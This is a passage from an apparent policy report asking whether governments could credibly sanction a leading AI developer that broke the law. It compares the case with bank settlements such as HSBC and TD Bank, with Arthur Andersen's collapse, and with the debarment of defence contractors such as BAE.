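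Less is publicly known about military and intelligence use. In a letter to the leaders of Congress, Lehane (2026) called frontier AI systems "strategic assets" that can strengthen cyber defence and shape the balance of power. His main example was Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers ran OpenAI's o3 model on the laboratory's own supercomputer for national security research. He was asking Congress to secure more computing capacity for the government, so he had reason to stress the models' importance. But he also described Los Alamos as an exception and said the government had underinvested in such capacity.

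The Los Alamos arrangement also suggests that the military would not have to lose a model on the day its developer closes. The government could keep running a copy on its own computers if the law allowed it, but the copy would gradually fall behind newer models and the company would have no staff left to fix it. Agencies that reach a model over the internet would lose it as soon as the developer switched it off. When the Pentagon decided to drop Claude in 2026, it allowed itself a phase-out period, which suggests that it could replace the model, but not immediately.

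### Losing ground to China

OpenAI's letters to the government contain the main steps of a security argument for leniency, although neither letter asks for immunity from punishment. Lehane wrote in 2026 that the United States leads in frontier AI but cannot take that lead for granted. In October 2025 he had written that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. If computing power and electricity determine which country leads, stopping a leading American developer would waste some of the country's advantage. An official could conclude that even a serious violation does not justify that loss.

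*Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who used similar reasoning to argue that if winning the race against China is existential, government bailouts seem like the natural endpoint. A government that accepted the case for a bailout would find it even easier to excuse a violation, because leniency costs the treasury nothing.

The argument that closing an American developer would help China is weaker than it looks when only one company has broken the law. China gains only to the extent that other American developers fail to take over the closed company's staff, chips and customers. They may also need time to match it in a field where it led. A delay of a few months would hurt the United States if the two countries were nearly level, but less so if the remaining American companies were well ahead.

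Security can also be a reason to punish. Lehane himself warned that frontier systems can help adversaries create new threats. If a developer hid how easily outsiders could steal its most capable model, sparing the company would protect an American supplier but might let China obtain the model. The defence minister, who would normally argue for leniency, might then want the harshest penalty.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

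Developers and officials have argued in public about whether the government would rescue an AI company from financial trouble. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit, originally meant for chip factories, to AI data centres. It also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, partly to counter Chinese competition.

On 5 November OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow chip financing. When asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly." She later said she had chosen her words badly.

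OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar-sounding remark in a podcast with the economist Tyler Cowen, saying that the government would end up as the "insurer of last resort" for AI. On 6 November he wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. He explained that the insurance remark concerned disasters such as a large cyberattack using AI, which only a government could deal with. He added that if OpenAI made mistakes it could not fix, it should fail, and that other companies would keep serving customers.

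David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout the same day. He said that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place.

Warren wrote to Sacks on 18 November, asking him to commit the administration to not propping up AI companies with public money. He had not replied by 28 January 2026, when she wrote to Altman. She observed that Altman had declined guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but had not rejected support for the whole industry, which would greatly benefit OpenAI. She asked him to list every form of government help the company had sought.

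Leicht thinks that OpenAI gains more from the impression that it is too big to fail than from an actual rescue. The impression reassures investors and gives officials a reason to keep supporting the company. It works best while nobody discusses it openly. Friar's remark damaged the impression by provoking the White House into publicly refusing a rescue, and a later administration would find it embarrassing to reverse that refusal.

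### Being rescued and being spared

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* sets two conditions for the frontier AI industry to be "too big to fail", meaning that the government would rescue it. First, an AI catastrophe must be possible on a scale that would force the government to respond. Second, the government must consider the industry important enough to the economy or national security to support after such a shock. The article treats the first condition as met until experts can rule out more of the disasters they warn about, such as AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. It argues that the second is becoming more likely because administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as vital.

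If both conditions hold, companies may take too little care because they expect the public to bear part of the loss. Economists call this charity hazard. Besides rescuing a bankrupt company, the government might pay for the emergency response, support the victims, or offer the industry cheap loans and contracts afterwards. The article briefly examines the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and finds that such help was quite limited, although the companies responsible relied on government emergency services. It also accepts that a disaster could bring a regulatory backlash, which would make a bailout less likely. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company and recommends compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in showing that developers take too little care. His employer did not fund the research.

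Albergotti argues that technology has no equivalent of a failing bank, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley and a technology company is really a group of talented people who can work elsewhere. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, almost all the company's employees said they would leave for Microsoft. If they had gone, OpenAI could have disappeared while their work continued under another name. The argument was strong for OpenAI in 2023, but the company has since promised to spend $1.4 trillion, and staff who can move in a week could not take its loans and half-built data centres with them.

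Even if Albergotti is right that no government would rescue OpenAI, a government might still hesitate to punish it, because punishing a violation requires action and refusing a rescue does not. An official who wants to avoid trouble can let a company go bankrupt and also let it escape punishment. Sacks's promise of no bailout is therefore weak evidence about the carry-through probability, q.

Bankruptcy and licence revocation would also affect customers differently. A bankrupt developer can keep its models running while a court reorganises its debts or a buyer takes over. Its shareholders may lose everything while the hospitals and banks that use the models see little disruption. Revoking the developer's licence would stop the service. A government could therefore reasonably believe that it could tolerate a developer's bankruptcy but not its closure.

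### Could a rival take over?

Sacks's reply about five companies relies on the difference between one developer and the whole sector. If the government closes one developer, the lasting damage depends on how quickly the others can replace it. Competition at the top is close enough for the leaders to change. Anthropic once trailed OpenAI and Google, but its models are now among the most powerful in the world. Rankings can show which models are nearly as good as Claude, but not how long a bank would need to get a different model working in its systems.

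Rivals would also need enough computers to replace a large developer that closed. Microsoft's finance chief said in October 2026 that demand for its computing services still exceeded supply, so rivals would probably be unable to serve everyone who switched to them at first. But the closure would also free the computers the developer had rented. Leicht argues that data centres and chips are easy to put to other uses, unlike a car factory, which loses most of its value when its owner fails. Rivals would still need new contracts to use the freed computers, and customers would meanwhile face shortages or higher prices.

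The sanction's credibility could depend on how quickly customers can replace the developer. In the earlier example, the government lost 10 units by relenting and 50 by revoking the licence. Suppose the 50 units come from a year without an adequate replacement, and the loss is proportional to the time without one. If customers could move in three months, the government would lose 12.5 units by revoking the licence, so it would still relent. It would revoke the licence only if customers could move in less than about ten weeks, or if the violation was serious enough to raise V. Measures that make a developer easier to replace therefore make the threat more believable.

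Leicht doubts that OpenAI is so separate from the rest of the industry. Its deals tie it to many other companies, and the public almost equates it with AI. If it collapsed, the others might lose their funding too. He wrote this when Anthropic's revenue was a small fraction of what it is now, so the industry may now depend less on one company. But OpenAI and Anthropic share many suppliers, and a panic about one could still spread to the other.

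An order to halt every frontier developer would be far harder to carry out than an order to halt one, because no domestic rival would be left to serve their customers. The same problem could arise if all the leading companies had broken the same rule, since punishing only one would look arbitrary.

### When voters turn against the industry

National importance does not guarantee political protection. Leicht points out that governments rescue companies for their jobs or strategic value, rather than their stock price. American carmakers got help in 2008 and 2009 because they employed many people in Michigan, a politically important state. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, which presidential candidates seldom fight over. AI is also unpopular, and he expected politicians of both parties to use that against it.

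The midterm elections of November 2026 supported this expectation. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. The Democrats' new majorities are at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

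The poll asked about AI and data centres together, which makes it hard to interpret. People who oppose a data centre near their homes may care about electricity prices and have no opinion on whether a developer should lose its licence. Still, a politician who punished an AI company in 2027 could expect more public support than one who did so in 2025, which raises V.

The new Democratic majority cannot easily force a president to act. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, and the Democrats have neither. They can hold hearings and demand documents. They also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and state attorneys general can sue companies without White House approval. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have already promised to investigate AI companies and chip exports.

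After Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the company's directors to reinstate him. The board had said it did not intend to bring him back, but it did so eleven days after he resigned. Five Democratic senators then demanded to know why the president had intervened, and Nvidia began looking for Democratic lobbyists. The episode shows that Trump, who remains in office until January 2029, was willing to lobby in person for the head of a strategically important company. It does not show that he would block a government penalty, because Huang had not faced one.

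## Did banks escape severe penalties because they were too important?

Large banks have escaped one severe penalty, the loss of their right to operate, partly because officials feared the damage it would cause. For years the largest also tended to avoid criminal conviction. Since 2014, however, several have pleaded guilty and stayed in business, and one spent seven years under a costly limit on its growth. Much of American prosecutors' caution came from the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

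### The end of Arthur Andersen

Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. It audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In March 2002 federal prosecutors indicted the whole firm for obstructing justice, because its staff had destroyed documents about their work for Enron. A jury convicted it in June. Ainslie's *Indicting Corporations Revisited* recounts that the firm agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August, which in effect closed it. About 28,000 people lost their jobs in the United States alone.

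The court fined Andersen only $500,000, which was trivial for a firm of its size. Losing the right to audit public companies destroyed the firm. Ainslie sees a clear causal connection between the conviction and that loss, although Andersen had other serious problems. Samuel Buell, a law professor who had worked on the Enron prosecutions, thinks the big accounting firms were exceptionally exposed because clients were paying for their reputation for honesty. Andersen was also already on a kind of probation after two earlier scandals, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*. Its fate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a carmaker, which can still sell cars after a conviction.

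In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction because the jury instructions had not required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong, but by then the firm had already collapsed. The Cato Institute's *Has Pendulum Swung Too Far* calls this a corporate death sentence carried out before the appeals were exhausted. A government can refund a fine but cannot restore a company whose staff and clients have left. Officials who hesitate to impose an irreversible sanction may therefore be worried about making a mistake as well as about the economy.

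Later in 2005 prosecutors had strong evidence that KPMG, one of the four remaining big accounting firms, had sold illegal tax shelters. A second collapse would have left large companies with three auditors to choose from. KPMG admitted wrongdoing and paid $456 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, a settlement in which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company meets certain conditions for a set period. Such agreements became a common way to deal with large companies.

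### How HSBC avoided a guilty plea

The British bank HSBC received the same treatment in 2012. Its American subsidiary had failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate, and drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the American subsidiary. Other parts of HSBC had handled payments for customers in Iran, Sudan and other sanctioned countries, and had removed the customers' names from the payment messages so that American banks would not block the payments.

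The fullest account of the HSBC decision is the House Financial Services Committee Republican staff's *Too Big to Jail* (2016), which draws on emails between Treasury officials. On a call on 4 September 2012, the head of the Justice Department's money-laundering section told other agencies that the department was considering a guilty plea. Her section had recommended one for violating the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to watch for money laundering. British regulators on the call were surprised by the possible plea and by penalties approaching $2 billion.

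Six days later George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He suggested that the United States was treating British banks more harshly than its own. He also warned that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial trouble to other institutions, especially in Europe and Asia.

The agencies spoke again the next day. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said that after a guilty plea it would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's American charter, its licence to operate. The British regulators answered that even the threat of revocation could cause a global financial disaster. The Justice Department was still strongly considering prosecution, but its leaders wanted to know more about the consequences.

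The department's prosecutors then stayed away from the calls for several weeks. On 7 November Attorney General Eric Holder joined a meeting with HSBC's executives, at which the department offered a deferred prosecution agreement on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis. Holder wanted it finished within a week. HSBC negotiated for another month and won changes. For example, executives with a failing compliance score would have lost the whole year's bonus under the first draft, but the final version applied only to senior executives and made the loss possible rather than certain.

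On 11 December HSBC admitted the violations and agreed to pay about $1.92 billion and accept five years of conditions. The bank was not convicted, and prosecutors charged none of its employees. *The Economist* reported that HSBC's share price rose that day.

Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee were investigating a Democratic administration, and the committee never officially adopted their account. The Justice Department also withheld its records, so the staff had to infer its motives from what Treasury officials had heard. But Attorney General Eric Holder's testimony supports their conclusion. In March 2013 he told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute when there were signs that charges would hurt the national or even the world economy.

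Two months later he said that people had misconstrued the remark. "Banks are not too big to jail," he told a House committee, adding that the department would bring any case it could prove beyond a reasonable doubt. But HSBC admitted the facts in its settlement, so a lack of proof does not convincingly explain the decision in its case.

The Justice Department does not seem to have had a reliable estimate of the damage a criminal case would do to the financial system. David Cohen, a senior Treasury official, testified that prosecutors had asked the Treasury about this and that it answered that it could not offer a meaningful assessment. Some of the strongest warnings came from Britain, whose government had its own reasons to protect a national champion.

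Officials could have doubted those warnings and still backed down. A 1 percent chance of a crisis costing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion, five times what HSBC paid. If the chance were 0.1 percent, the expected loss would be $1 billion. Nobody could say which probability was closer to the truth, so the decision depended heavily on whose guess officials believed.

### The law on ending a bank's charter

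The hearing that worried regulators comes from a law that Congress passed in 1992. If a national bank is convicted of money laundering, the U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter* requires the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, to announce an intention to end the bank's charter and to schedule a hearing. If the conviction is for a Bank Secrecy Act offence, such as failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme, the Comptroller can choose whether to do so.

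Even a compulsory hearing does not have to end in revocation. The Comptroller must consider whether senior managers knew of the crime, whether the bank had policies meant to prevent it, how fully the bank cooperated, what controls it has added since, and whether the local community would still have adequate banking services if the charter were revoked. The listed factors do not include the stability of the national or global financial system.

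Prosecutors had recommended that HSBC plead guilty to Bank Secrecy Act offences, for which the hearing was optional, so the British regulators were warning about a step the OCC could have declined to take. The OCC could have removed much of the danger from a guilty plea by deciding in advance not to hold a hearing.

American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used* reported in 2024 that no regulator had revoked a charter under the law in 32 years. Banks had avoided hearings in several ways. HSBC and U.S. Bancorp obtained deferred prosecution agreements, so neither was convicted. Riggs Bank pleaded guilty to a Bank Secrecy Act offence in 2005, but another bank had already agreed to buy it. A bank can also plead guilty to an offence that the law does not list, such as obstructing an examination.

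Daniel Stipano, who worked at the OCC for 30 years, told American Banker that a hearing for a significant bank could harm the wider financial system and economy. In practice, he said, "it never really comes to this."

Prosecutors who fear the consequences of an automatic penalty can avoid triggering it by charging a different offence. Congress required the Comptroller to start proceedings after a laundering conviction but left prosecutors free to choose the charge, so the requirement may have made laundering convictions less likely. An AI law that automatically revoked a developer's licence after a conviction for hiding test results could likewise make those convictions less likely.

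### Guilty pleas without lost licences

After the criticism of the HSBC settlement, prosecutors found a way to convict large banks without closing them. In May 2014 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to conspiring to help American clients evade taxes and agreed to pay about $2.6 billion. Weeks later BNP Paribas of France pleaded guilty to violating American sanctions and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion. In both cases prosecutors first consulted the regulators, who assured them that the bank could keep its licences. Instead of revoking BNP's licence, New York's banking regulator suspended some of its dollar-payment business for a year.

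Neither plea caused the disaster officials had feared in 2012. The assurances also made the convictions less severe, because each bank knew before it pleaded guilty that it would survive. Prosecutors thus raised q, the carry-through probability for a criminal conviction, by reducing S, the loss that a conviction would cause.

They used a more elaborate version of this approach in 2024 with TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian group. It was the tenth-largest bank in the United States, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Customers had laundered about $671 million through its accounts, sometimes with the help of employees. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) describes five employees who took payments and helped move more than $39 million in criminal proceeds to Colombia. According to the agreement, senior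 managers were also to blame because they knew that the bank's monitoring was inadequate but kept its costs flat.

The bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy, including conspiracy to launder money, and its holding company pleaded guilty to the Bank Secrecy Act offences themselves. The charter law does not list the conspiracy offence, and a holding company has no bank charter to lose, so the OCC did not have to hold a hearing.

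Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) accused prosecutors of "absurd legal gymnastics" and of choosing the offences to avoid a hearing. She also asked whether they had consulted the banking regulators. The Department of Justice replied that it had consulted them and considered their views on possible collateral damage, but it did not answer the accusation about the choice of offences. Prosecutors may also have found conspiracy easier to prove than laundering, but that would not explain why the holding company, rather than the bank, pleaded guilty to the other offences.

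TD's penalties totaled about $3.09 billion. The bank's own criminal fine was $500,000, the same as Andersen's. Most of the rest came from its holding company's $1.43 billion fine and a separate Treasury penalty. To fine the holding company, prosecutors used a provision that had never been used before. It allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day of a violation, and prosecutors counted 3,587 days.

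TD also accepted five years of probation and a three-year outside monitor, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). The most restrictive part of the settlement may have been a limit on growth. Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) reports that TD agreed to keep the total assets of its American banks at or below $434 billion. ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* explains that the OCC can make TD shrink by up to 7 percent if the bank misses the deadlines for fixing its controls. A 7 percent cut would be about $30 billion.

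### Seven years under a growth limit

TD's asset cap was modeled on a sanction against Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks. Under pressure to meet sales targets, its employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond the assets it held at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The limit would last until the bank had improved its governance and risk controls to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction, which took until June 2025.

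Investors took the cap seriously. Wells Fargo's shares fell by about 9 percent on the next trading day, while the whole market fell by about 4 percent. By contrast, Coffee (2022) concludes in *Crime and the Corporation* that fines, even record ones, seldom affect a company's share price.

By a rough calculation, the asset cap cost Wells Fargo about $30 billion in profit over seven years, more than fifteen times what HSBC paid. This assumes that without the cap the bank's assets would have grown by 5 percent a year, and that each additional $100 of assets would have earned $1 of profit a year. The true loss was probably smaller, because the bank could return unneeded capital to its shareholders. The bank also fell behind competitors. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, grew by more than half between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, while Wells Fargo shrank slightly.

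The cap did little harm to anyone other than Wells Fargo. The bank could still accept deposits and make loans, and customers it turned away could use other banks. In 2020, when the government needed banks to lend to small businesses during the pandemic, the Federal Reserve exempted those loans and kept the rest of the cap. The cap therefore had a large S and a small D, the part of the collateral damage that falls on the state.

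The Federal Reserve also did not have to renew the cap, which stayed in force until the bank met the conditions for lifting it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against an AI developer would lapse unless the secretary of commerce renewed it. A sanction that continues by default is easier to maintain because officials do not have to defend a new decision every few months.

The table compares the five bank cases.

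| Bank and year | Legal outcome | Payment | Effect on the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, 2012 | Deferred prosecution agreement | About $1.92 billion | Five years of conditions |
| Credit Suisse, 2014 | Guilty plea | About $2.6 billion | Kept its licences |
| BNP Paribas, 2014 | Guilty plea | Nearly $9 billion | Lost some dollar-payment business for a year |
| Wells Fargo, 2018 | Federal Reserve order | No fine in the order | No growth for seven years |
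| TD Bank, 2024 | Guilty pleas by the bank and its holding company | About $3.09 billion | Limit on American assets; outside monitor |

### What the larger samples show

Five prominent cases could give a false picture of how often large companies escape punishment. Law professor Brandon Garrett has built a database of federal actions against companies since 2000. An early version contained 2,163 convictions and guilty pleas, according to the University of Virginia. He also sorted the cases against financial institutions from 2001 to 2015 by type of crime and separated guilty pleas from agreements that avoid a conviction.

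Bank prosecutions were rare before 2008 but then increased. In 2015 federal prosecutors settled a record number of bank cases, and companies of all kinds paid them more than $9 billion in penalties, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Brandon Garrett on The Rise in Bank Prosecutions*. In *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions*, Garrett (2016) thinks that concerns about banks being "too big to jail" remain. He found that prosecutors did not routinely impose fines large enough to deter, made poor use of the compliance terms in their agreements and seldom charged individuals.

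The increase did not last. Garrett (2020), in *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, counts $14.15 billion in corporate penalties during the last twenty months of the Obama administration and about $3.4 billion in a comparable period under Trump. A company estimating q therefore has to consider who will be in office when the authorities discover a violation, possibly years later.

*Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, identifies 38 companies that had received more than one agreement allowing them to avoid conviction. Of these, 36 had appeared on a list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. This is consistent with the suspicion that prosecutors treat large companies more leniently, but does not prove it, because a bank with 200,000 employees has more chances to break the law twice than one with 200. A fair test would compare large and small companies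 that had committed similar offences, including those that prosecutors never charged. Garrett's database does not allow that comparison either, because it contains only cases that led to some formal action.

The claim that a conviction destroys a company is easier to test. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, used Garrett's data to trace publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found that none had failed because of the conviction. In a draft of the study, reported in Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 36 of 51 convicted companies were still in business and listed on the same stock exchange, and another 11 had merged or been bought. Markoff concludes that prosecutors should convict more companies and save deferred prosecution for extraordinary cases.

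His sample is biased towards this conclusion if prosecutors offered deferred prosecution to the companies they thought a conviction would destroy, because the convicted companies were then the sturdier ones. Andersen is missing from the sample because it was a partnership without traded shares. The sample is also small. Even if prosecutors had chosen the 51 companies at random, a true failure rate of almost 6 percent would produce no failures about one time in twenty. An official might accept that risk for an ordinary manufacturer but not for a bank that processes a large share of the world's payments.

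The guilty pleas after 2010 partly fill this gap, because they involved some of the world's largest banks, including Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas. In 2015, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays, Royal Bank of Scotland and Citigroup's subsidiary Citicorp also pleaded guilty, to conspiring to manipulate currency prices, and all four stayed in business. Together with Markoff's results, these cases make it hard to argue that a conviction alone destroys a company. A conviction is more dangerous when it also stops a company from doing its main business. This happened to Andersen, and debarment from government contracts can do the same to an arms manufacturer.

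### Was the feared damage real?

The officials who spared HSBC in 2012 probably overestimated the damage from a guilty plea. Two years later, prosecutors obtained guilty pleas from banks of comparable importance without causing a crisis. The prosecutors had regulators' assurances by then, but the OCC could have given similar assurances for HSBC.

No large American bank has lost its charter for money laundering, so the fear of revocation is untested, but there are good reasons to take it seriously. A bank lends out most of the money that customers deposit, so it cannot repay all of them at once. If depositors expect it to close, each has reason to withdraw first, and the withdrawals can ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. Scheduling a charter hearing might be enough to start such a run. Runs can also develop fast. In March 2023, almost nine years after its guilty plea, Credit Suisse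 suffered withdrawals so heavy that the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to a rival.

Trouble at one bank also spreads to others. Banks owe each other large sums and rely on each other to complete payments, so the failure of one can leave others short of money the same day. Depositors may begin to doubt similar banks that have done nothing wrong. The British regulators were worried about this kind of contagion when they warned about HSBC.

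A hearing would be less dangerous for an AI developer than for a bank, because an AI developer has no depositors. Customers who hear that a regulator may revoke the developer's licence can start testing a rival's model while they continue to use the old one, and the developer's computers will keep working. The regulator could therefore investigate, give the company time to answer and announce a closing date months ahead.

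A developer that depends on new capital might still run short of money if investors or lenders withdrew while a hearing was pending. But the damage would usually emerge over weeks or months as the developer missed payments, giving the government more time to respond than it has in a bank run.

In some ways, closing an AI developer could be harder than closing a bank. Deposits are largely interchangeable, and American authorities have long experience moving them from a failing bank to a healthy one over a weekend, under procedures that banks must help plan in advance. A hospital that has built its records system around one company's model cannot switch to another model that quickly. No agency has practised taking over a developer and running its models for existing customers.

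Andersen may be a closer comparison to AI developers than HSBC is. It sold a skilled service in a market with few competitors. When it collapsed, its clients found new auditors within months, as they had to, and many of its staff joined the rivals that took those clients. The lasting effect was a market with four large firms instead of five. If a government closed a leading AI developer, the remaining companies would be even harder to punish, as KPMG was after Andersen.

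## Do defence contractors lose government business when they break the law?

Small defence contractors regularly lose government business when they break the law, but the largest usually keep theirs. In the clearest exceptions among large contractors, the government could buy the same thing from another company. For a company that makes missiles or warships, exclusion from government work has nearly the same effect as losing a licence, because it has few other lawful customers.

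### How the government excludes a contractor

The rules are in *Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most purchases by US agencies. Debarment excludes a company from new contracts with the whole executive branch, generally for no more than three years. Suspension does the same while an investigation or court case continues. The supply-chain exclusion that the Pentagon used against Anthropic in 2026 is a separate power, which requires a risk of sabotage rather than a past offence.

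An agency needs only "adequate evidence" to suspend a contractor, and an indictment is enough. To debar one, it needs a conviction, a civil judgment or proof that serious misconduct more likely than not took place. A formal proposal to debar also excludes the contractor before the agency makes its final decision.

Each agency has a suspending and debarring official who decides whether to exclude a contractor from government contracts. If several agencies have an interest in a contractor, they agree on which will lead. The official does not have to act even when the grounds for exclusion are proven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*.

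The test for debarment is whether the contractor is "presently responsible", meaning that the government can trust it now. Once the agency has grounds for debarment, the contractor has to show that it can be trusted. The official considers whether the contractor reported the violation itself, cooperated with investigators, repaid the money, disciplined the people at fault and improved its controls. A company that cheated the army two years ago and has since replaced its managers may pass, while one that stole less may fail if it blames a junior clerk and changes nothing.

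Agencies may exclude a contractor only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment". This restriction makes sense for a sanction that an agency official can impose without a judge or jury, but it weakens the threat of exclusion. An official who reads the regulation strictly has to leave most of the deterrent effect on other contractors out of V, the value of punishing, because deterring them does not make this contractor more trustworthy. A contractor that expects to be forgiven after a quick reform also has less reason to obey the law.

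An agency head can keep buying from an excluded contractor by stating a compelling reason in writing. Existing contracts can continue unless the agency head decides otherwise, but the agency needs a compelling reason to extend them or add new work.

Suppose a contractor wins $10 billion of new orders a year and earns 10 percent on them. A three-year debarment would cost it $3 billion in profit. If agencies waived the debarment for 80 percent of the orders, the loss would fall to $600 million. The waivers would also spare the armed forces most of the harm from losing a supplier, since they could still buy whatever nobody else makes. Waivers therefore make officials more willing to debar the contractor, but they also give the contractor less to fear.

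The official often signs an administrative agreement with the company instead of excluding it. The company typically promises to change how it is run, and may have to accept an outside monitor or remove managers connected with the offence. Like the deferred prosecution agreements that banks signed, this replaces a severe sanction with supervision, and the company can still compete for every contract.

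The government is rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation. The first four proposed rules, summarised by the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), did not cover the part on debarment. Agencies have meanwhile adopted interim texts, and the one for debarment made no major changes, according to *Suspension And Debarment* (Robbins and Nguyen, 2025), an annual review by two former debarring officials.

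### Small companies and large ones

Agencies report their exclusions to the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee, which published its figures for the 2023 fiscal year in December 2024. The figures include individuals as well as companies, and a contractor that an agency suspended and then debarred appears in both counts.

| Fiscal year 2023 | Suspensions | Debarments | Administrative agreements |
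|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 96 | 211 | 24 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 2 | 315 | 2 |
| Other agencies | 325 | 483 | 21 |
| Total | 423 | 1,009 | 47 |

The Defense Department signed about one agreement for every nine debarments, while the other agencies together signed one for every 35. Defence contractors may be better at negotiating their way out of exclusion, but the difference could also arise because the agencies deal with different kinds of offender. The committee does not sort its cases by company size.

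Robbins and Nguyen sorted the companies on the government's public list of excluded contractors by size. They found that agencies continued to exclude small American companies far more often than large ones in the 2025 fiscal year. They generally counted a company as small if it had fewer than 100 employees or annual revenue below $10 million, and they had to rely on business databases that may contain errors.

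This difference alone does not show that officials favour large companies, because there are so few large companies to exclude. The advocacy group POGO reported in *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002) that 43 contractors received over 45 percent of contract dollars in 1999. If officials excluded one contractor in a hundred each year without regard to size, they would exclude one of those 43 about every two years, and hundreds of small contractors over the same period.

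Exclusion has also become less common for everyone. The committee's suspensions, proposed debarments and debarments totalled 3,358 in 2019, according to Bradley's *Suspension and Debarment Annual Report Key Takeaways* (2021). In 2023 they totalled 2,597, a fall of 23 percent. Robbins and Nguyen call the 2025 level at the agencies they follow "shockingly low". They suggest several possible reasons, including staff cuts and better behaviour by contractors. They also say that officials now often talk to a company before taking formal action, and that the company improves its compliance programme to avoid exclusion.

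The threat of exclusion may be working well if companies reform without being excluded. But if companies learn that they can nearly always avoid exclusion by improving their compliance programmes, they have little to fear beyond the cost of those improvements.

### What investors expected

Share prices offer another way to compare contractors. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, studied how share prices reacted to press reports of fraud investigations, indictments and suspensions in military procurement. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's price change that overall market movements do not explain. If a contractor's shares fall by 5 percent on a day when their usual relation to the market would predict a fall of 1 percent, the abnormal return is minus 4 percent.

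On average, the news significantly reduced the value of the companies involved. The economists used a place among the top 100 defence contractors as a sign of influence. Companies in that group lost significantly less value than others, even after the economists controlled for company size.

When investors read that a contractor is under investigation, they estimate what it will lose in fines, legal costs and contracts. A top-100 contractor has more government business at risk than a company of the same size outside the top 100, so its shares should fall further if the government is equally likely to exclude either one. Shares in top-100 contractors fell less, which suggests that investors thought the government was less likely to stop buying from them.

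Another explanation is that the news surprised investors less. In 1985 the Defense Department's inspector general, Joseph Sherick, told Congress that 45 of the top 100 contractors were under criminal investigation. If investors already expected trouble at a large contractor, its share price would have partly fallen before the newspapers reported it. Share prices also reflect what investors expected the government to do, which may differ from what officials later did, although deterrence also depends on expectations.

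### BAE and the contractors that are "too big to debar"

In *FCPA Sanctions*, Stevenson and Wagoner (2011) gave this problem its usual name, "too big to debar". They argue that the government relies so heavily on a few large suppliers that these companies are practically immune from debarment, even if they violate the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. Fines do not make up for this, because they are small compared with the contracts that bribes can win and the chance of detection is low.

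Stevenson and Wagoner's case study is BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms manufacturer. In March 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to a conspiracy that included false statements about its measures against bribery. It paid a $400 million fine, and in the following year the US government awarded it more than $6 billion in contracts. Stevenson and Wagoner attribute the failure to debar BAE to fear of the "collateral consequences".

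The fine was less than 7 percent of the value of those contracts, but comparing it with profit is fairer. If BAE made a 10 percent profit on the contracts, the fine equalled two-thirds of one year's profit from them. That is a substantial loss, but debarment could have eliminated all profit from new contracts for several years.

The choice of charge also helped BAE. A bribery conviction could have triggered compulsory exclusion under European procurement rules, but BAE pleaded guilty to a different offence. Prosecutors later avoided a hearing on TD Bank's charter through a similar choice of charge.

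The government had some reason to spare BAE. Its American subsidiary built the army's Bradley fighting vehicle, which no other company was ready to produce, and prosecutors had charged only the British parent. But an official could have debarred the parent and left the subsidiary free to supply the army, because under the Federal Acquisition Regulation a debarment extends to a company's affiliates only if the official names them and gives them notice.

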